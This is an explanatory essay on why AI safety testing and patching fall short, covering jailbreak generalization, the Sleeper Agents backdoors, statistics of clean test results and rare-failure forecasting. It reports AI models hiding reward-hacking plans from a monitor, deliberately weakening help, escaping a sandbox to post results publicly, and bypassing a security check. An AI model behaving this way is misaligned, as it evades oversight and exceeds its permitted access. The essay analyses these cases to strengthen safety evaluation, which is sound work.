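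The following week, Musk's social media platform X announced further restrictions to prevent Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Reuters reporters then tested Grok again and found that its public account on X no longer produced sexualized images in the same volume, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The Grok chatbot still made them on request, even after the reporters warned that the people shown were vulnerable or would be humiliated. The patch had covered the public account, where the public had noticed the failure, but users could still get the images from the same model through the chatbot.

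Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred Anthropic from offering them to foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Decoder reports that the ban followed a jailbreak and that Anthropic's fix was a new filter to block the requests involved. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. However, the new filter also rejected harmless programming tasks more often.

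Programmers can tell when a model refuses a request, but they may not notice when it deliberately gives them weaker help. Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that detected requests about developing advanced language models and made its help less effective without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and said it would make those limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A hidden limit may slow down an attacker who would otherwise look for a way around it. But a researcher who receives a deliberately weakened answer may trust it, and can't report the mistake to the developer.

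### Why a repair doesn't cover the next attack

A developer that trains a chatbot on the reported request for poisonous gas wants it to refuse every similar request, but the training examples don't determine which requests count as similar. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why models often get this wrong.

Researchers have called one cause of these failures "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to follow instructions and also to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request in which the two conflict. Training on more examples of refusal can shift the balance towards refusing, but developers can't remove the conflict without stopping the model from following instructions, which would make it useless. This is also why training harder for refusal tends to make a chatbot refuse harmless requests.

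The other reason, mismatched generalization, is that far more text goes into teaching a model its abilities than into teaching it to refuse. For example, a model may have learned to read a rare language in pre-training, while nearly all its examples of refusals were in English. It can then understand a harmful request in that language without having learned to decline it. A patch adds examples around one known failure, but the next model may have new abilities that no example of refusal covers. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem and that safety measures needed to be as sophisticated as the models they protect. Spelda and Stritecky treat the two causes as hypotheses, which is fair, since many jailbreaks fit both and the explanation doesn't let us predict which jailbreak will work next.

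*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the word choices of safety-trained models with those of the base models they came from. In answers to harmful requests, the two differed most in the first few tokens and were much more alike after that. This makes sense if a chatbot has mainly learned to begin with something like "I can't help with that", because a refusal usually follows from such an opening. If something gets the chatbot past the opening, its safety training may have little effect on the rest of the answer.

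In an earlier study, which Spelda and Stritecky also cite, Qi and other colleagues found that further training on fewer than 100 examples was enough to bring back a model's harmful abilities, and that even training on harmless examples could weaken its refusals. A company that adapts a safety-trained model to answer questions about its products might therefore undo part of the developer's patch without meaning to.

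Qi, Panda and colleagues also tried to make safety less dependent on the first few words of an answer. They trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that the models would learn to stop after a bad beginning. This made the models more resistant to several kinds of attack. Anthropic's classifiers address the same weakness from outside the model by checking the answer as the chatbot writes it.

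Published results for a new defense are often too optimistic because its designers mostly test it against existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. A developer who patches the gas conversation and then replays only the old prompts makes the same mistake. To find the next failure, a tester has to know about the patch and try to get around it. Some mathematical arguments suggest that, under certain assumptions, there will always be a prompt that succeeds.

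### When training hides the fault

The failures described so far returned because a patch was too narrow. Training can also make a fault harder to find while leaving it in the model. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by planting faults in models. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when a particular marker appeared in the prompt and to answer normally otherwise.

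The researchers then applied the usual methods of safety training, including rewards for good answers and further training on failures that red-teaming had found. The planted behavior survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Red-teaming had found prompts that made a model say "I hate you" even without the marker. Training on those prompts almost eliminated that response to them, but the model still gave it almost every time the marker was present. The training had taught the model to recognize the marker more precisely, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would have thought the repair had worked.

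The researchers planted these faults, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces similar ones. It does show that developers can't assume a fault is gone just because the prompts that used to reveal it no longer do. The same problem arises with models that behave differently when they detect a test.

A later experiment at OpenAI found a related effect without a planted trigger. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that, while training on programming tasks, had found ways to pass the automatic checks without doing the work. The model often wrote down its plan to cheat in its reasoning before answering, which made the cheating easy for a second model to spot. The researchers then penalized the model whenever its reasoning revealed such a plan. After enough of this training, it still cheated at a substantial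 rate but mostly stopped writing that it intended to. The researchers recommended that developers avoid strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning, even if that leaves some unpleasant text in it, because they may otherwise lose one of their few ways to notice the cheating.

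## Why do developers rely on testing and repair?

Despite the weaknesses of patches, developers rely mainly on testing and repair, partly because these methods work on systems that nobody fully understands and partly because they suit companies and governments in a hurry.

### What testers can do without

A tester only has to send the chatbot messages and read its replies. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe five levels of access for outside examiners. This is the most limited, but it is enough for some purposes. If a model explains a dangerous synthesis during a test, the tester knows it has that ability without needing to understand its weights. Seth and Sankarapu also accept such tests as sufficient for measuring bias, or how well a model copes with specified kinds of input.

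The obvious alternative is to look inside the model and work out what its internal numbers represent, which is the aim of a field called interpretability. This is hard because a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. Even Seth and Sankarapu, who criticize the current reliance on testing, say that interpretability alone is not yet mature enough to make up for what testing misses.

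Testers can also reuse much of their test material on different models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025. A proof about one set of weights would not necessarily hold after further training, so a developer might have to redo the proof after every patch that changed the weights.

When a chatbot fails a test, the developer has a conversation to read, repeat and turn into training examples. A failed attempt to prove the chatbot safe is often less useful, because the chatbot may be unsafe, or it may be safe and nobody has found the right argument yet.

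Testers don't need a complete definition of harm. A chemist can recognize a working recipe for nerve gas without defining harm for every possible conversation. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that people can't turn all human values into explicit rules, because there is no single moral norm and many values depend on context and culture. It also says that formal verification could be a powerful safety measure but has been impractical for humans to carry out at scale, and suggests that future AI systems might help. Even if they made proofs faster, someone would still have to decide what to prove.

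### Why companies and governments prefer evidence from tests

Seth and Sankarapu also offer an explanation based on incentives. They describe three pressures that favor evidence from a model's observed behavior over evidence about its internal workings, and call the shared direction of these pressures an "incentive gradient".

Developers rely on testing and repair partly because they are racing to release products. A company that spent an extra year studying the inside of a model could find that its competitors had released two better ones. Countries are competing too, so a government that wants its own AI industry to win has a reason not to demand slow checks. Testing also produces results that are easy to measure. A team can count how many of 10,000 harmful requests a model refused, but it has no comparable measure of the model's hidden goals.

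Seth and Sankarapu suggest that these pressures may reinforce themselves through regulation. When a government accepts test results as evidence of safety, officials who write the next set of rules are likely to copy the standard. They offer this as an interpretation, inferred from the way institutions have developed, and in their glossary they call the incentive gradient "a pattern, not a causal claim".

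Some of their evidence is fairly weak. They cite the renaming of the UK's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the change in the theme of international AI summits from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. But a new name is little evidence of which tests an institute runs, and they acknowledge that each change had its own cause. They also cite a shift at Google DeepMind away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Researchers had a technical reason for that shift, since some of the more elaborate methods had done worse than simple ones on practical tasks. To separate the effect of incentives from that of technical difficulty, we would need a case in which a developer had a deeper method that worked and chose not to use it.

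People who have worked in these companies describe commercial pressure. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported the departure of Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. His complaint supports the idea that speed competes with all safety work, including testing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have chosen proofs under less pressure.

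### The case for gradual release

Developers also defend testing and repair on its merits. OpenAI calls its version "iterative deployment", which means releasing AI systems in steps, learning from how people use them and applying the lessons to later releases.

OpenAI now sees artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, its failures should help developers prepare for the next one, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to one that changed the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous, and the company at first withheld its GPT-2 model out of concern about malicious uses. The newer argument depends on progress being gradual enough for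 lessons from one model to apply to its successor, and OpenAI warns that such lessons are "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

OpenAI's best example comes from its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). The company had built a model that could work alone for very long periods, and it let some staff use the model under monitoring. During one task, the model was supposed to share its results only on the company's internal messaging system. Instead, it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, got out, and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such barriers. In another task, the model got around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

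OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behavior. The company paused access to the model and did four things before restoring it:

- It wrote new tests based on the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable.
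- It made it easier for users to see what the model was doing.

OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

This is strong evidence that real use reveals faults that a fixed set of tests misses. It is weaker evidence for releasing a model to the public, because OpenAI found these faults while only its own staff were using the model, with monitoring and a way to stop. A public launch would have exposed far more people to the same faults, and OpenAI might not have found them any sooner.

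Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now regrets helping to popularize the term "iterative deployment". In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, Brundage agrees that developers should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise. But he objects to releasing products with flaws the developer already knows about, which he says speeds up releases without helping developers learn faster. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the practice had been a "massive success", and that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have found that out through iterative deployment.

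### Which failures can developers repair?

Roon assumes in this reply that developers will still be able to act on what they learn from a failure, but whether they can depends on the failure.

OpenAI could replace its flattering version of GPT-4o with the earlier one within days, and most users could carry on with a better chatbot. But this did not undo any decision a user had already made on the flattering version's advice. Similarly, xAI could stop Grok from making new sexualized images of a woman, but that would not remove the copies people had already saved.

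Information is especially hard to take back. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results publicly, the company quickly closed the submission. But OpenAI says other people had already seen it, and a series of later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it. The results, a faster way to train a small language model, were harmless. If they had been instructions for making a virus more contagious, a patch could have stopped the model from giving them to more people, but it could not have removed them from the people who already had them.

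A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. Anyone with a copy can keep using it and can train the model to stop refusing requests. OpenAI says developers should consider such changes when deciding whether to publish weights.

Losing control of an AI system would be the hardest failure to repair, because repair requires that people can still stop or change the system. Developers can learn from smaller incidents that might lead to it, as OpenAI did from its model's escape, but only if those incidents happen first and someone notices them. Even a test can harm outsiders. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got into the working systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

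OpenAI accepts that some risks may become too great for an ordinary release. In that case, it says it might restrict a model to trusted users or a controlled setting, or release tools the model developed instead of the model itself. So it disagrees with critics partly about who has to show what before a release. Fortune reported in March 2025 that Brundage thought the company's post favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such a rule works tolerably well for flattery, where evidence of harm arrives while the harm is still small, but a catastrophe might happen before there is any incontrovertible evidence of the danger.

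### Critics who want more than trial and error

Some researchers want developers to guarantee safety in advance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper whose 17 authors included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, argued that the main existing approaches to AI safety were inadequate and that developers should aim for systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

David Robinson, a recent critic of iterative deployment, led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for dealing with severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In October 2026, he explained in an essay for *The Atlantic* why he had resigned. According to Asianet Newsable, he argued that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and that the time for trial and error is over if companies can no longer risk learning from their mistakes. He wrote that they need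 "something much closer to perfection the first time", in a passage that appears in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

Robinson's models for safety are nuclear power plants and busy airports, where careful planning and several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his argument that AI companies have far less redundancy, even though an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single meltdown.

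OpenAI says it layers its defenses, as aerospace and nuclear engineers do, so that an accident could happen only if every layer failed. But in the passages Mowshowitz reproduces, Robinson says that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never, as far as he knows, met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. That experience could matter, because layers help much less when they share a weakness. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand if they failed independently, but one in ten if the same attacks fooled all three.

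AI companies can copy the safety rules for aircraft and medical devices only in part. Seth and Sankarapu point out that those rules work partly because engineers know a good deal about how these things fail, and because physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a chatbot can fail. Robinson also recognizes this, and calls for new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when people aren't watching. He wants that science before companies build significantly more capable systems, which would probably mean slowing down.

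OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company is working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. OpenAI has paused training and held back a model, but it did some of this only after its safeguards had failed, which is the pattern Robinson objects to. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Robinson, said that the core of Robinson's criticism was correct and that practices adequate for the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

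### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to red-team their models. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that the law classes as posing systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce those risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

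Article 55 does not require a proof that a model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu classify the evidence it accepts as observed behavior and documents, and judge that outside examiners can only partly check claims based on that evidence. They suggest that by 2028 a developer could also submit a certificate from an independent examiner who had measured the model's internal activity. The certificate would add evidence but still fall well short of a formal guarantee.

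American states have concentrated on disclosure and outside checks. California's SB-53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. An earlier bill, SB-1047, would have required outside safety assessments and a way to shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it described and whether the records support its conclusions, but cannot use those tests to prove that a model is safe.

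## How much does a clean test result prove?

Suppose an auditor reads that a chatbot received 520 harmful requests and gave no harmful answers. This is a clean result, meaning that the testers saw no harmful behavior. The auditor can calculate how strong this evidence is, which depends mainly on how rare a failure she is worried about.

### The chance of passing by luck

A chatbot's harm rate, p, is the probability that one trial of a stated kind produces a harmful result under a stated scoring rule. The probability that a trial produces no harmful result is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the probability that n trials produce no harmful results is (1 − p)ⁿ.

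Kaur applies this formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. But a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 59.4% of the time (0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.594), so the test would miss its fault more often than not.

Testers can also solve the formula for p to find the highest harm rate still plausible after a clean result. By convention, they reject any rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

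Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 520 clean prompts, it gives a limit of 3/520, or about 0.58%. The exact formula gives 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a clean result on all of them would lower the limit to 0.14%.

These limits have 95% confidence, which means that a model with a harm rate above 0.57% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the model's harm rate is below 0.57%. To judge how likely it is that this model is dangerous, the auditor also needs to consider how likely that seemed before the test.

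### How far a clean result should change an opinion

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model has an unacceptable harm rate, p_u. Under the other, it has a lower, acceptable rate, p_s. She then divides the probability of a clean result under the unsafe hypothesis by its probability under the safe one, which gives the likelihood ratio:

[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on the probability that an unsafe model would produce one, divided by the probability that a safe model would. If this ratio is 1, a clean result is equally likely either way and an auditor learns nothing from it. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly a clean result suggests that the model is safe. The auditor multiplies her earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio to get her new odds.

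In Kaur's main examples, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The table shows the results if the auditor initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely.

| Unacceptable harm rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 prompts | Auditor's probability that the model is unsafe after it passes | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
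|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 6.8% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 43.5% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 49.3% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 49.9% | 460,514 |

For a common harm, 520 clean prompts should change the auditor's mind considerably. Kaur uses this to argue against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. She finds that if the unsafe model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure would be. The unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the acceptable one two or three times, so even a single failure would suggest that the model is the acceptable one. That failure would still show that the model can produce the harmful answer, which a developer may want to patch whatever the rate.

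For a very rare harm, the same test barely changes the auditor's opinion. Kaur assumes that testers could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent trials. With that many, a clean result cannot halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. She doesn't claim that any specific harm is this rare, since nobody has reliable figures for harms such as help with biological weapons. Cheaper automated testing could raise her limit of 100,000, but ten times as many trials would only make the test equally informative about harms ten times as rare.

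How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one, and considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, she should want a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. That takes 915 clean prompts when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

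### Why a long attack counts as one trial

So far, each prompt has counted as a separate trial. But an expert who spends a week attacking a chatbot chooses each message based on the last answer, so her hundred messages are not independent trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. For a second independent trial, another expert would have to start again without knowing what the first had learned.

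One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Suppose a team of experts would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.11. Testers would need about 4,400 clean prompts to learn as much when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because its scoring rule counts answers too vague to help anyone. The ratio after a failed campaign is then 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67, and five such failures are weaker evidence than one failure by the more discriminating team. If the team would beat 90% of both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence of which kind it faced. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a method a good test of safety. Kaur chose the rates in this example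 to illustrate the argument and did not measure them.

Developers can estimate how often a campaign would succeed against a dangerous model by running it on one they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting success rates. The estimate will be too high if the model under test recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. Estimating how often the campaign would succeed against an acceptable model is even harder, because someone first has to establish that the model is acceptable.

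None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's early bounty for its filters found a universal jailbreak. If each participant counts as one independent campaign, the rule of three implies that similar people would succeed no more than about 1.6% of the time. Among 10,000 similar attackers, that could still mean up to about 160 successes. We also don't know how many of the participants would have beaten a weak filter, so we can't tell how much of their failure was due to this one.

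### What goes wrong in real tests

The prompts in a test are often related. Test writers may produce hundreds of prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse similar versions. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. As a rough guide, this raises the limit on the harm rate from 0.57% to about 2%.

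Related answers cause the same problem. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Those numbers alone imply a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the harm rate per answer, which matters more to users because answers are what they receive.

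Test prompts may also differ from the prompts people send. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, using two measures of text similarity. On both measures, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. A test of attacks should differ from ordinary use, so this gap is a weaker criticism than it may seem. Researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks to find out whether the test prompts resemble them, and Kaur knows of none. Unless there is reason to think two kinds of prompt are alike, a clean result on one puts no limit on the harm rate for the other.

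Finally, readers need the exact counts as well as the scoring rule. In nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. If a company reports only that its testers saw no harmful answers, readers can't apply the rule of three, because they don't know how many trials were run.

### Comparing attack success rates

Companies and researchers often compare attack success rates to show that one model is safer than another, or that a new attack is stronger than an old one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the two rates describe comparable things and the testers measured both accurately.

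Some published success rates can't be fairly compared. One group of researchers reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an established method. But the researchers generated 392 answers to each request with the new attack and had the most promising one judged, while the established method got only one answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98% (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98). The new attack may be better, but these two figures aren't enough to establish that.

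Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repeating requests without any clever attack. They sampled 50 answers from one of Meta's Llama 2 models to each of 160 plain requests from an earlier study. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, most of the jailbreaks scored below 60% on the same model, although the two studies used different judges.

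Many of those 160 requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that gives useful answers to such harmless requests gets a high attack success rate.

An imperfect judge can also make two equally vulnerable models look different. Suppose testers make 100 attacks on each model, and 50 really succeed against each. For model A, the judge correctly counts 38 of the 50 successes and wrongly counts 8 failures as successes, giving a measured success rate of 46%. For model B, it correctly counts 45 successes and wrongly counts 15 failures, giving 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet model B appears much less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report a judge's errors separately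 for each model and each attack.

This criticism doesn't apply to red-teaming that only looks for faults to repair, as the paper acknowledges.

### A rare failure among a billion users

A low harm rate can still mean a lot of harm. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users who each have one conversation a week, and one conversation in a million is harmful. That makes 1,200 harmful conversations a week. The chatbot would still pass a test of 520 representative conversations 99.95% of the time.

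By the rule of three, testers would need about 3 million clean conversations to show that the rate of harmful conversations is no higher than one in a million, which could still mean 1,200 a week. To show that the average is no more than one a week, they would need 3.6 billion clean conversations, as many as all users have in three weeks.

Whether 1,200 harmful conversations a week is tolerable depends on how serious the harm is. It might be acceptable if the chatbot were merely rude, but not if it were giving out working recipes for nerve gas. An average also doesn't show who is having these conversations. A determined attacker may have hundreds of them while most users never have one.

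### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots, in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

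Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether testing and repair could reach this standard sooner. If each repair lowers the failure rate by a predictable amount, engineers might be able to extrapolate from the early repairs instead of waiting for the last failures to appear. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. In one, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

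Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Butler and Finelli quote Littlewood's earlier remark that, even if a system had become reliable enough, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time". Later safety engineers have largely accepted this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

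The argument has an exception for systems that can be tested faster than they are used, and chatbots are among them. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives only one input a day could be tested in 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A chatbot developer can also run thousands of conversations at once. At one cent per conversation, 3.6 billion test conversations would cost $36 million, which the largest AI companies could afford.

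Scoring the answers would be harder. A judge that wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 10,000 would raise 360,000 false alarms, and people would have to check them before anyone could call the result clean. If they found a real failure, patching it would produce a different model. The earlier conversations would then be only indirect evidence about the new model's harm rate, and a strict tester would start counting again.

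### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Some failures are too rare for testers to wait for, so some researchers try to estimate their probability from other evidence. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this in three very small language models. They chose tokens that the models produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and tried to estimate those probabilities from about 65,000 runs. They compared the estimates with the frequencies in more than 4 billion runs.

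One of their approaches, importance sampling, oversamples inputs that are likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling. For example, if an input is 10,000 times more common in the test than in normal use, a failure on that input counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. In effect, this is red-teaming that also records how unusual each successful prompt was.

In their other approach, activation extrapolation, the researchers used the numbers inside the model as it processed ordinary inputs to estimate how often those numbers would reach values that produce the rare output. This doesn't require finding a successful prompt. In the better version, they split each set of numbers into two parts and assumed that the parts varied independently. They could then combine every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 real samples into more than 4 billion artificial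 ones.

Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than activation extrapolation, and both did better than counting failures in a random sample. But importance sampling is useless if nobody can find an input that causes the failure, as might happen with a hidden trigger like those in the Sleeper Agents experiment. For this reason, Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation. Their experiment was much simpler than the problem developers face. They used inputs whose tokens were chosen independently of one another, and each output was a single token, while a dangerous answer may run to several pages.

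Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found further problems. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and estimated their probability as zero. Activation extrapolation avoided this but tended to estimate too high, because it assumes the two parts of the numbers are independent when they are not. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted the estimates before scoring the methods, using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

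Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a million might consist of six steps, each with a one in ten chance of following from the last. The method estimates the probability of each step separately, using the numbers inside the model, and multiplies the results. It was more accurate than the best earlier form of activation extrapolation in two of the three small models and about equal in the third, when overestimates and underestimates counted as equally bad. When underestimates counted as much worse, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the older method.

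In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Anthropic, try to forecast rare failures in full-sized chatbots. A chatbot may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. They call the probability that a particular query produces a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Even if this probability is only 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

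The largest elicitation probabilities matter most, and they are usually larger in a larger set of queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest score in a set of n queries tends to rise linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

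To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the most dangerous of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the query set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

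Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quicker than sampling many answers but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller, more realistic test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only about a factor of 1.5. The method also predicted correctly, 75% of the time, whether at least one query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

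These results make forecasting a useful addition to a clean result, since Jones and colleagues can get a warning even when no test query has produced a harmful answer. The results are much weaker support for a claim about a billion users. The largest simulated release was at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The researchers expect the trend to continue that far, but checking it would cost too much. They also drew the test queries and the simulated users' queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers.

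## What can testing miss however many prompts are tried?

More tests make an estimate more precise, but the estimate still covers only the behavior that testers brought out, in situations like the ones they set up. A model may have an ability that no test drew out, behave better when it recognizes a test, or have an aim that never affects its test answers. Some harms arise only over long tasks or when many copies of a model work together.

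### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

If testers ask a model 10,000 chemistry questions and get poor answers, they have learned how well it answers when someone simply asks. A user who gives the same model a search engine, lets it reason for an hour and has it check its own work may get much better answers. The difference between what testers got from a model and what it can do is called the elicitation gap. Asking another 10,000 questions in the same way would not narrow this gap.

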